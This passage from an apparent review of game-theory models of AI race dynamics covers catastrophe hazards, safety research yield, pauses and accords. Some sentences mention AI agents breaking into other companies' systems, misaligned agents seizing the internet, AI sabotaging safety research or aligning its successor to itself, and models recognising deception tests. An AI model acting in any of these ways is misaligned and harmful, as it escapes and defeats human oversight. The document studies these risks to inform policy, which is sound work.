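The result changes if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh show that the cutoffs then remain above zero however close *g* gets to 1. When *g* is high, a firm that races gains only a little extra growth, but it also moves away from the threshold very slowly and faces little danger for years. The benefit and the danger shrink together, so neither comes to outweigh the other. In the example, racing remains an equilibrium near *g* = 1 as long as the yearly hazard rises by no more than 1.4 percentage points for each unit of distance.

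That race is much safer, though. If the hazard rises by 1 percentage point per unit, the chance of disaster over ten years of racing is 22 percent when *g* is 0.5 and 2.5 percent when *g* is 0.95. Faster safety research can therefore be very valuable even if nobody slows down because of it.

The shape of the hazard also determines how much a mistake about the threshold matters. A firm that is slightly above the threshold by accident faces the full danger if the hazard is constant, but hardly any if it is proportional.

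### When rivals can hide their progress

Hidden capabilities weaken restraint to a degree that depends on the hazard and on how long they stay hidden. In an extension of the model, a system becomes profitable, dangerous and visible to the rival only after a fixed lag.

Below the lower cutoff, firms can't sustain pacing however short the lag, and above the upper cutoff they can sustain it however long the lag. Between the cutoffs, they can sustain it only if the lag is short enough. In the example, the longest lag that allows pacing is about seven months at a hazard of 3.2 percent and about four years at 4 percent. Secrecy is therefore most harmful when the danger is only just great enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as METR, follow their internal research.

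Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes a related problem in a model of two firms, where a firm that stops developing can never start again and the danger ends only when both have stopped. If each firm learns of the other's decision late, each tries to outlast the other, and they push the frontier further than they otherwise would.

### When waiting makes AI safer but nobody waits

David Tan's model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also makes AI safer with time, but developers have only one decision to make, which is when to deploy. After τ years of research, the AI is safe with probability

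π = 1 − e<sup>−*a*τ</sup>,

where *a* is the rate of safety learning. This is the formula from the two-dates model. At *a* = 0.1, the AI is safe with a probability of 39 percent after five years.

Suppose deployment costs 10, and a safe AI is worth 100 to the first developer to deploy and nothing to the other. An unsafe AI causes each a loss of 100. If π is the probability that the AI is safe, the first to deploy expects 100π − 100(1 − π) − 10, and the other expects −100(1 − π). Both bear the same expected loss from an unsafe AI, so being first is better once π exceeds 10 percent, which takes about 13 months. A developer with no rival would wait until it expected to gain from deploying, which happens when π exceeds 55 percent, after eight years.

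Tan calls the gap between these two points the suicide region. Developers in this region deploy even though they expect to lose by it, because they expect to lose at least as much if their rival deploys first. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000 instead of 100, a developer with no rival would wait 25 years, but rivals would still deploy after 13 months. A limited disaster would not slow them down either if it only convinced them that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought.

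Easier alignment doesn't make this race safer. If *a* doubles, π reaches 10 percent in half the time, and the developers deploy then, with the same 90 percent chance of catastrophe. As in the simple race for a fixed prize, they use the whole benefit of safety research to deploy sooner.

This bleak result depends on what a developer expects to happen if it holds back. Tan assumes that the rival will deploy at that moment anyway, so holding back prevents nothing. If both waited eight years, the first to deploy would expect to break even and the other would expect to lose 45. After 13 months, each expects to lose 90. But the first deployment ends the game, so neither can punish the other for breaking an agreement to wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can see each other speed up and respond, so greater danger can restrain them.

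Tan proposes changing the payoffs. Sharing the prize would work if the runner-up's share were large enough. In the example, after five years of research, it would need to be 46 percent of the gains to stop developers from deploying before it was in their joint interest. A penalty that only the first to deploy pays would also work, because it doesn't cancel out. It would have to be twice what a catastrophe costs each developer, and Tan concedes that nobody could put up that much money against a global catastrophe. A smaller penalty would still delay deployment somewhat.

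### Does the threshold rise by itself?

All of these calculations assume that safety improves at a rate developers can't affect, which Tan lists as a limitation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss an argument for racing that alignment research depends on ever stronger systems. If it does, the assumption fails. In *The Checklist*, a plan for AI safety, the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman treats access to frontier technology as a large part of what makes a company's safety work possible.

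That is a reason for a company not to fall behind its rivals, but it is weaker evidence that the frontier itself has to keep moving. If every company slowed down together, each would still have access to the best existing systems. Whether the frontier has to move then depends on how much more researchers could learn from those systems.

In the two-dates model, delaying powerful AI may have no benefit. Suppose that only research done in the last two years before powerful AI is useful, because earlier systems are too different. The chance of being ready is then 18 percent, whether powerful AI arrives in five years or in seven. In that case, a delay helps only if it gives researchers more time to study suitable systems.

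In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the same dependence means firms must slow down more to stay safe. Suppose the threshold rises at 0.25 plus a quarter of the frontier's speed. If the firms race, it still rises at 0.5, as in the earlier example. But if they slow down, so does the threshold, and the fastest safe pace is one third of full speed instead of one half. The minimum hazard at which joint pacing beats joint racing rises from 3 to 4 percent. If the threshold rises only when the frontier moves, at half its speed, firms on the threshold can stay safe only by stopping completely, and the hazard must be at least 6 percent to make that worthwhile.

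Racing could also slow the threshold's rise by drawing people and computing power away from safety research. This would not change the firms' choice if the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. But if the hazard grows with that distance, the slowdown makes racing more dangerous and pacing more attractive.

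## What happens when safety is a stock of research?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models a race in which safety is a stock of knowledge rather than a threshold. The model estimates how much danger rival labs add by hurrying, but the estimate depends on a guess about how effective safety research is.

### From computing power to hazard

The race takes place during a takeoff period, which starts when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Capability, *F*, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. In the baseline, each lab uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. Its total computing power, *K*, doubles every six months.

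If a lab puts a share *x* into capability research, capability advances at a pace of

φ(*F*) × √(*xK*).

The factor φ(*F*) grows tenfold during the takeoff period because stronger AI helps build its successor. A lab that cuts its research share from 50 to 25 percent finishes after 22 months instead of 18. The delay is only four months because of the square root and because computing power keeps growing.

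Safety knowledge, *S*, starts at zero and grows each month by

σ × *y*(*s*), with *y*(*s*) = ½ + ½√(*s*/0.05).

Here σ is the safety yield and *s* is the share of computing power used for safety research. The multiplier *y*(*s*) equals 1 at the baseline share of 5 percent. Half of the baseline learning needs no dedicated computing power, because a lab learns from studying the models it already runs. The other half comes from dedicated computing power, which has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the safety share makes learning only 50 percent faster.

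The hazard rate is

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × pace] × e<sup>−*S*</sup>.

Here *h*(*F*) is the state risk per month and *k*(*F*) is the step risk per unit of added capability. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion.

The baseline yield is 0.086 a month. A year of research at the usual effort adds 1.03 to *S* and multiplies every later hazard by e<sup>−1.03</sup>, or about 0.36. A year of research would lower a system's hazard rate from 10 percent a month to 3.6 percent, and a second year would lower it to 1.3 percent. At this yield, the hazard at a given capability and pace halves about every eight months.

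A slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at each level, which adds state risk. In the baseline, the extra knowledge reduces risk by more than the extra time adds.

### Where the numbers come from

Four of the inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's proposals for American regulation. The project offers these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about how difficult alignment is. Gan assumes or fits the other inputs.

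| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period at full speed | 18 months | Example figure |
| Risk of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Example figure |
| Risk under a cap on each company's monthly risk | 40% | Example figure |
| Number of labs | 3 | Example figure |
| Computing power for capability research, safety research and customers | 50%, 5%, 45% | Assumed |
| Part of the full-speed hazard that is state risk | Half | Assumed |
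| Part of the full-speed hazard in the upper half of the capability scale | Three quarters | Assumed |
| Prize for the leading lab, as a share of the industry's final value | Half | Assumed |
| Discount rate | 3% a year | Assumed |
| Safety yield | 0.086 a month | Fitted to the 40% figure |
| Effect of a year's head start on the odds of winning the prize | Multiplies them by 2.5 | Fitted so that racing labs choose 50% research |

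The assumed shares are roughly realistic. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) reports that Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research computing power for safety in one week of 2026, compared with 9 percent in the model.

Gan fits the yield by treating the 40 percent figure as the result of a 12-month pause in capability at the start of the takeoff period, while safety research continues and computing power stays constant. A 75 percent risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40 percent risk to 0.511. The first system remains in use during the pause, which adds 0.018. The year of research must therefore reduce the remaining hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, a factor of 0.36, which requires a yield of 0.086.

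This interpretation probably overstates the effect of research. The AI Futures Project expects its cap to work partly by getting companies to withdraw misaligned models and use safer but more expensive designs, neither of which is research. The yield also depends heavily on a figure that nobody measured. If the project had written 60 percent instead of 40, the same method would give a yield of about 0.037, and the hazard would take 19 months to halve instead of eight.

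### Why the labs race

Each lab chooses a constant research share and keeps its safety share at 5 percent. If there is no catastrophe, every lab gets a business worth *B*, and one also wins a prize worth 3*B* for commercial leadership. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. A catastrophe caused by any lab's AI destroys the value of all three labs.

Suppose all three labs use 50 percent of their computing power for research, and one of them considers finishing a month later. If all three took the extra month, the cumulative hazard would fall by 0.0825. If only one lab does, the hazard falls by a third of that, which raises that lab's expected payoff by 2.75 percent. But discounting over the extra month reduces the payoff by 0.25 percent. The lab's chance of winning the prize also falls from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, which reduces the payoff by another 2.5 percent.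 The gain and the loss are equal, so no lab has a reason to change its pace.

If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab and all three finish a month later, each gets the full benefit of the lower hazard and keeps its one-in-three chance of the prize, so it loses only 0.25 percent from the delay. The common rule that maximizes the labs' joint profits lengthens the takeoff period to 69 months and lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 5.8 percent. If every lab also had to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, the best common rule would lower the risk to 4.1 percent.

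The yield of safety research in the model comes from a guess about a single year's pause, but the low risk under the common rule requires research to remain just as effective for nearly six years. At a given capability and pace, safety knowledge reduces the hazard by a factor of about 5 after 18 months and about 380 after 69 months. If the rule is allowed to delay the end of the takeoff period by no more than 12 months, the lowest risk it can achieve is 47 percent.

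The model also leaves out one of the main worries about competition, that labs will neglect safety work. Gan fixes the safety share because the labs' payoffs don't include income from customers, so a lab that could choose the share would move all the computing power it uses to serve customers into safety research.

### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

Racing labs go faster than the common rule because they compete for the prize and because each bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. Gan removes these causes one at a time.

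| What the labs take into account | Research share | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| They compete for the prize, and each counts a third of the hazard it adds | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They compete for the prize, but each counts all of the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize, and each counts a third of the hazard it adds | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
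| A common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 percentage points, which is 91 percent of the gap between the race and the common rule. Removing the shared-hazard problem first lowers the risk by 42 points, which leaves 39 percent of the gap due to the contest. The contest's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

The order in which the two causes are removed matters because they multiply each other. A month saved is worth 0.25 percent to a lab through discounting and 2.5 percent through the contest. Because the lab counts only a third of the hazard, it keeps speeding up until saving another month would add three times the sum of these, or 8.25 percent, to the cumulative hazard. That limit would be 0.75 percent without the contest and 2.75 percent without the shared-hazard problem. Removing either cause also removes the extra speed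 that the two produce together, so that reduction is attributed to whichever cause is removed first. For a government that could fix only one problem, the useful comparison is between the risks that would remain, which are 12 percent without the contest and 33 percent without the shared-hazard problem.

If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap when it is removed first, 20 percent when it is removed second, and 44 percent on average. The common rule then leaves a risk of 3.8 percent.

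None of these percentages comes from a measurement of how much labs care about winning. Gan sets the contest's strength at the level that makes labs choose a 50 percent research share, so the model counts anything else that makes real labs hurry as part of the contest. For example, lab leaders may hurry because they think the danger is small. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent, discounting and the shared-hazard problem alone would push labs beyond a 50 percent research share, without any prize for speed. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for an extremely bad outcome, though not specifically for a full-speed takeoff.

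### When the calibration fails

No strength of contest makes 50 percent research an equilibrium if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 percent, the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, a year's pause would leave the risk above about 49 percent, or state risk makes up more than about 79 percent of the full-speed hazard.

A shorter takeoff period makes each month of waiting more dangerous because the same 75 percent risk is spread over fewer months. In the baseline, at 50 percent research, an extra month lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.108 through added knowledge and raises it by 0.026 through longer exposure. With a nine-month takeoff period, these figures are 0.110 and 0.064, and a lab whose rivals choose 50 percent would do better either by almost stopping or by going as fast as it can.

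This is a serious limitation, because the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts for the takeoff period range from 9 to 18 months. Labs would still race in a short takeoff if the contest kept its baseline strength. In the nine-month case, they put 95 percent of their computing power into research, finish in seven months and face a 77 percent risk. A common rule would reduce that risk to 9.8 percent.

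### If alignment is harder or easier

Harder alignment means a lower safety yield. In the next table, the yield varies, while the strength of the contest and the danger of each system before any safety research stay fixed.

| Safety yield per month | Risk if labs stayed at 50% research | Research share that racing labs choose | Risk in the race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.065 | 86% | 95% | 89% | 7.4% |
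| 0.086 | 75% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 0.108 | 63% | 61% | 66% | 4.9% |
| 0.129 | 51% | 78% | 59% | 4.3% |
| 0.172 | 32% | 95% | 44% | 3.5% |

Labs go faster than in the baseline both when alignment is harder, because they learn less from each month of waiting, and when it is easier, because less danger is left for another month to remove. If the research yield is zero, waiting only prolongs the exposure, so even a rule common to all labs would not slow them down.

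Easier alignment still makes the race safer. The labs' extra speed cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit at the three higher yields, so risk compensation is only partial. Under a common rule, the risk changes little with the yield because a longer delay can make up for a low yield.

### More labs, open findings and one careful lab

With two labs instead of three, each uses 11 percent of its computing power for research and the risk is 53 percent. With four, each uses 95 percent and the risk is 81 percent. Each additional lab gives the others one more rival to take the prize from and reduces the share of the hazard that each lab takes into account.

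This comparison assumes that the total hazard at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each lab's AI instead adds its own fixed danger, adding labs beyond the third can slow every lab down, because the prize becomes a smaller part of the industry's value. Total risk still rises in every case as the number of labs grows from one to five. Gan gives each new lab as much computing power as the others have, whereas the firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model divide a fixed pool of resources.

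If all three labs published all of their capability findings immediately, they would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. A lab that sped up its research would speed up the whole industry by a third as much as if all three had sped up. It would get a third of the benefit of finishing earlier and add a third of the hazard, so the ratio of benefit to hazard would be the same as under a common rule. The labs would therefore slow to the pace of the common rule without being forced to.

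Publication would achieve less in practice than in the model, because labs delay releases and keep some research private, and because foreign rivals can read what domestic labs publish. The model also leaves out the possibility that people would use published findings to cause harm. *Racing to the Precipice* considers a different kind of disclosure, which reveals how capable each team is.

A lab that slows down alone achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. The rivals slow down because each now has nearly an even chance of winning the prize and therefore more to lose in a catastrophe. But if the assumed prize were smaller, a slight slowdown by one lab would make the others speed up.

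Even if all three labs promised to follow the common pace, the promise would not hold without enforcement, because each lab would gain by breaking it. Another paper by Gan, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), is about how rival countries could monitor such a promise.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super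 Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and leaves each lab's reward for going faster unchanged. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. In the model, legal force would not change the pace either.

Although the agreement does nothing about speed, its audits could still reduce the risk substantially by getting labs to do more safety work. If they led every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent and the pace didn't change, the risk would fall from 75 to about 46 percent. But racing labs would also raise their research share to 75 percent, leaving no computing power for customers, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent.

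The model doesn't represent the audits themselves, so it can't show whether they would uncover a dangerous system. If an auditor's findings led a company to postpone its next training run, the accord would slow that company down after all. But the accord doesn't require companies to postpone, and a company that did so alone would be in the position of the one careful lab.

### If safety knowledge fades or also advances capability

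The low risk under a common rule depends on three assumptions about safety knowledge: it works equally well on stronger systems, it doesn't lose value over time, and labs can produce it without also advancing capability. The next table shows the effect of changing each assumption separately in Gan's equations, with the common rule's research share kept at 0.06 percent and the full-speed risk at 75 percent.

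| Assumption | Takeoff period | Risk under the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Knowledge loses half its value between the first system and the last | 69 months | 14% |
| Knowledge loses 2% of its value every month | 69 months | 26% |
| A fifth of safety computing power also advances capability | 45 months | 20% |

Knowledge from early safety research may not carry over to later systems. For example, a test that catches deception in today's models may not work on a model that can recognise the test. If half of the research's value is lost by the time of the last system, a year of research at the start multiplies that system's hazard by 0.60 instead of 0.36. This loss matters especially under the common rule, because labs following it do most of their safety research on weak systems, spending the first 64 of the 69 months in the lower half of the capability scale.

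Loss over time reduces the stock even more on a long schedule. If knowledge loses 2 percent of its value a month, the stock can never exceed 0.086/0.02, or 4.3, however long the labs wait. After 69 months it is 3.2, compared with 5.9 if nothing is lost. The 2 percent is only an illustration, but some loss seems likely, since a method for checking one type of AI may be useless once developers switch to another design.

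Separating safety from capability research may be the least realistic of the three assumptions. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two. If a fifth of the computing power used for safety also advances capability, labs that keep their safety share at 5 percent would reach the end of the takeoff period in 46 months, even with no dedicated capability research. They could follow the 69-month schedule only if they also cut safety research. The commercial success of training on human feedback suggests that such overlap can be large.

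The overlap matters less for a policy that does not change the pace. If labs raised their safety share to 25 percent at their customers' expense and did not speed up in response, the risk would fall by 29 percentage points in the baseline. In Gan's variants of the model, it would fall by 28 points if a fifth of safety computing power advanced capability and by 21 points if half of the knowledge carried over.

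A regulator who had to fix the labs' shares in advance would gain most from knowing whether safety work advances capability. Gan finds that, across ten versions of the technology in which it does not, the best fixed rule leaves a risk within 0.28 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could achieve with the same kind of rule. When the possibilities also include versions in which it does, the gap can reach 5.9 points in the main case, because the regulator no longer knows how much delay a rule will cause.

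The AI Futures Project proposes to deal with the overlap by requiring labs to do a minimum amount of safety research and publish the code and results. A lab that used the computing power set aside for this research to improve its products would then pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The project acknowledges that labs might keep their best systems out of the published research to avoid revealing how those systems work, which would make the research less relevant to the systems that matter most.

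## When does slowing down reduce risk?

In 2026, employees and leaders of AI companies began publicly calling for ways to slow AI development. Models that treat safety as a stock of knowledge can show when a delay would make a catastrophe less likely and when it would only prolong the danger.

### What the 2026 proposals would do

The July 2026 petition *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support international work on pacing tools but does not call for an immediate slowdown. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi contrasts this with the demand for a pause, which would stop the development of stronger AI now. One signatory, Dean Ball, had in mind a temporary slowdown that would still leave progress much faster than it is today.

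In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems. Amodei believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for alignment. The plan starts with outside evaluators working inside each company, then adds common limits among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments.

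*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable but proposes legal speed limits. It also rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, an assumption that makes waiting useless in some models. Anthropic had already delayed training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), and Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the July break-ins had forced his company to pause its own training.

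The AI Futures Project offers four options for American regulation, with example numbers.

| Option | Example |
|---|---|
| Pause improvements in capability | All computing power serves customers |
| Set minimum shares of computing power | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research |
| Restrict which models can help with AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier |
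| Cap each company's risk | Less than 1% existential risk a month, as outside assessors judge it |

The project suggests starting with the simplest option and moving towards the risk cap, using only one of the two options in between. It is confident that aggressive pacing would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030.

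### The value of a month

Suppose a lab stops improving its AI for a month, continues its safety research, and then develops AI exactly as it would have done without the pause. Gan, in the paper on risk ceilings, measures the benefit in cumulative hazard. Let *A* be the hazard that still lies ahead, *m* the safety knowledge gained in the month, and *w* the state risk of keeping the present system in use for that month. The new knowledge removes roughly a fraction *m* of the later hazard, so a short pause is worth about

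*mA* − *w*

per month.

For example, if the hazard ahead is 0.5 and a month's research removes 5 percent of it, the research lowers the hazard by 0.025. If the present system adds a hazard of 0.01 while the lab waits, the pause reduces the total risk. But if the hazard ahead is only 0.1, the research lowers it by 0.005 while waiting adds 0.01, so the lab would do better to continue.

Gan traces this condition to Damon Binder (2021) and to Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The condition relies on the distinction between state risk and step risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) also use. If safety research produces no knowledge, *m* is zero and the month of delay only adds exposure to risk.

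The next table applies the formula to Gan's baseline, which has an 18-month takeoff period and a 75 percent risk at full speed. During the pause, the lab devotes its usual share of computing power to safety research.

| When the pause starts | Later hazard removed, per month | Hazard added by waiting, per month | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| Month 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
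| Month 16 | 0.079 | 0.088 | −0.009 |
| Month 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

A one-month pause at the start lowers the total risk from 75 to about 72 percent. A pause late in the takeoff period makes a catastrophe more likely, because the current system is already dangerous and less hazard lies ahead.

The benefit of a pause also depends on how the lab uses its computing power. If it moves its capability researchers' computing power into safety work, it learns 2.16 times as fast, and a month's pause at the start saves 0.255. If it uses all the computing power to serve customers, as in the AI Futures Project's first option, it still learns from the models it runs, but the same pause saves only 0.057.

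Slowing down throughout the takeoff period is less effective than pausing at the start. In Gan's model of a race between labs, an extra month added by slowing down throughout saves only about 0.083, mainly because the labs use more dangerous systems for part of that month.

An early pause is worthwhile over a wide range of assumptions about alignment. A one-month pause at the start would reduce risk even if safety research were 50 times less productive, because the first system is assumed to add so little danger. If that system carried a hazard of 0.12 a month instead of 0.002, and nothing else changed, a pause at the usual level of safety research would no longer help. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned group of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet, which would mean a much higher state risk. In that case, taking the dangerous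 system out of use may help more than stopping work on the next one.

### Is it better to pause early or late?

The formula favours an early pause if safety research is equally productive throughout. But stronger AI may make that research more productive, because researchers can both study it and use it as labour. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to deceive or manipulate anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for using AI as labour because human alignment researchers are too scarce and too slow.

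In a model with a safety stock, this means that safety work yields more as capability rises. A late pause then adds more knowledge per month, and that knowledge has less time to become outdated, but the systems developed before the pause are less protected. Gan compares these effects for a 12-month pause in which the lab moves its computing power from capability research to safety work, then resumes AI development at its original pace.

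| Safety yield at the end, relative to the start | Knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to pause | Risk if the lab pauses at the start | Risk if it pauses in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Even a tripled yield does not by itself make it worthwhile to delay a year-long pause. This is partly because a year of intensive research at the start already removes 89 percent of the later hazard, so better research could remove at most the other 11 percent. But a one-month pause saves about 6 percent more hazard at month 12 than at the start if the yield triples and no knowledge becomes outdated. The best time for a pause therefore depends on its length as well as on how much AI helps with safety research. Bostrom's paper, as Gan describes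 it, also includes a model with several phases in which a later pause can be worth more.

The AI Futures Project favours slowing down late. It objects to fixed shares of computing power because they create most of the delay while AI is still relatively weak. It argues that time is more valuable later, when going too fast is more dangerous and more capable AI can help with alignment and governance. If the safety tax peaks with systems moderately more capable than people, that is another reason to save the slowdown for the period around the peak.

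The argument for slowing down is strongest when most of the late danger is step risk, which comes from the transition to a more capable system. If much of it is state risk, which builds up the longer a situation lasts, waiting with a highly capable system can be worse than moving on. The project's risk cap would reduce that exposure if it led companies to withdraw misaligned models.

AI can also make safety research less reliable. A misaligned system might sabotage the research or align its successor to itself. The project's nine-month restriction on research models would delay AI's ability to do this. A modeller who assumes that the safety yield rises with AI capability also assumes that people can trust the results, or at least check them. If checking becomes harder as AI improves, the yield could fall instead, which would strengthen the case for an early pause.

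### Can a regulator limit both danger and delay?

A government that slows its own labs may want to promise that monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that rivals will not overtake those labs. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is. In Gan's example, the total hazard from all labs must not exceed 0.0492 a month, and each level of capability must arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed.

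Without any safety knowledge, the final system in the takeoff period would have a state risk of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety knowledge must reduce that risk by a factor of 57, which takes 4.05 units of knowledge. If a lab put all its computing power into safety research, it would gain 0.236 units a month in the baseline. It would therefore need at least

4.05/0.236 = 17.2 months.

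The takeoff period can last up to 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted 12. If safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 57 percent, as productive as in the baseline, no schedule can satisfy both promises. The actual threshold is higher, because a lab that put everything into safety would never build the final system.

Gan then constructs a schedule in which, for the first 12 months, the lab leaves its AI unchanged and uses all its computing power for safety research. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow its original development path using one eighth of that power instead of one half, and use the rest for safety research. This schedule keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as in the baseline. This threshold is higher than 57 percent because the lab must use some computing power for development and must control step risk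 as well as state risk.

At 69 percent productivity, this schedule leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed baseline. Customers receive no AI services until month 30. Over five years, they lose only 13 percent of the value they would have received, because the lab returns to normal service after the takeoff period.

If a regulator knew that safety research was at least as productive as in the baseline, it could let the lab stop for 7.5 months instead of 12 and keep serving customers afterwards. This would reduce the five-year value by 4.1 percent, though the value in the first two years would still fall by about half. The risk would again be 8 percent if productivity was exactly at the baseline level.

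The 12-month schedule fails even at baseline productivity if half of the early safety knowledge no longer applies to the stronger systems that exist by the end of the takeoff period. Gan does not show that every other schedule would fail.

A monthly ceiling on risk also only weakly limits the total. Thirty months at the ceiling would add up to a 77 percent risk. The actual total is lower because the lab reaches the ceiling only at the end.

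Regulators could instead fix the shares of computing power, which would determine the development dates but leave the risk uncertain. Gan compares the rules under ten models of how safety research might work.

| Rule | Change in the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | Falls by 15 to 71 percentage points |
| Pause, with research computing power moved to safety | Falls by 21 to 68 points |
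| Monthly risk ceiling | Ranges from a rise of 24 points to a fall of 74 |
| Older models for AI research | Ranges from a rise of 12 points to a fall of 36 |

The rules that move computing power into safety early are the most reliable. The last two cause more of their delay late in the takeoff period, when waiting is dangerous. If safety research produced nothing, the minimum shares would raise the risk by 5.4 points and the restriction to older models would raise it by 16.8 points.

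A regulator could also change the permitted speed as it learns more. Gan cites Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) as showing that an adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across the different ways of learning about a technology's dangers. In Gan's model, the regulator is instead uncertain about how well safety research works, and must choose its rule before finding out.

### How long can rivals keep to a pause?

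The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods, and copying helps less as the gap closes.

*Agreements Have a Clock*, another paper by Gan, builds this into a model with a leader and a follower six months behind. If both race, the risk of catastrophe is 80 percent. If only the leader pauses for 12 months and does safety research, the risk falls to 29 percent, but a longer pause would let the follower overtake. If both pause, they can wait longer, and the risk falls to 27 percent after a 12-month pause, 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36.

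These figures apply only if the danger ends everywhere once one country completes the takeoff period safely. If the other country must also complete its own takeoff safely, a joint 24-month pause leaves a 79 percent risk. The benefit of a long pause therefore depends heavily on whether the first safe system can protect everyone from later ones.

An agreement also has to remain attractive to both countries. In Gan's example, each values mutual restraint at 2.5, a race at 1 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. If one country detects the other's secret advance in time, it restarts its own development and the two race. Cheating then brings no gain as long as the chance of detection is at least 32 percent, because

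0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1 = 2.5.

Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later can advance faster. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. After one year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7 months. This leaves inspectors less time to detect cheating, so they must monitor more intensively, at greater cost. In the baseline, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

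| Change from the baseline | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| A country needs two months to restart development | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The agreement cannot start |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and does not copy its progress | The agreement cannot start |
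| The countries are equally capable, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. A successful secret advance also doesn't always decide the race. In the baseline, a follower that overtook the leader during a 36-month pause would still finish the takeoff period after the leader. The model applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a country could use it for military advantage.

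Greater danger doesn't always make an agreement easier to sustain. If the countries expect the baseline risk of 75 percent at full speed, a race is initially so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the threat is credible immediately, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement can hold for only a few days. Cheaper monitoring would lengthen that period to about five months.

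A rival that keeps racing also weakens the case for slowing down late. In Gan's model, a risk ceiling lowers the chance that the leader's own systems cause a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, and a restriction to older research models lowers it to 68 percent. But when Gan includes the follower, the global risk rises from 80 percent to 97 percent under the ceiling and 87 percent under the restriction. Both rules slow the leader when AI is already very capable, which gives a less careful follower time to reach the same level. By contrast, minimum shares of 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety lower the global risk to 41 percent.

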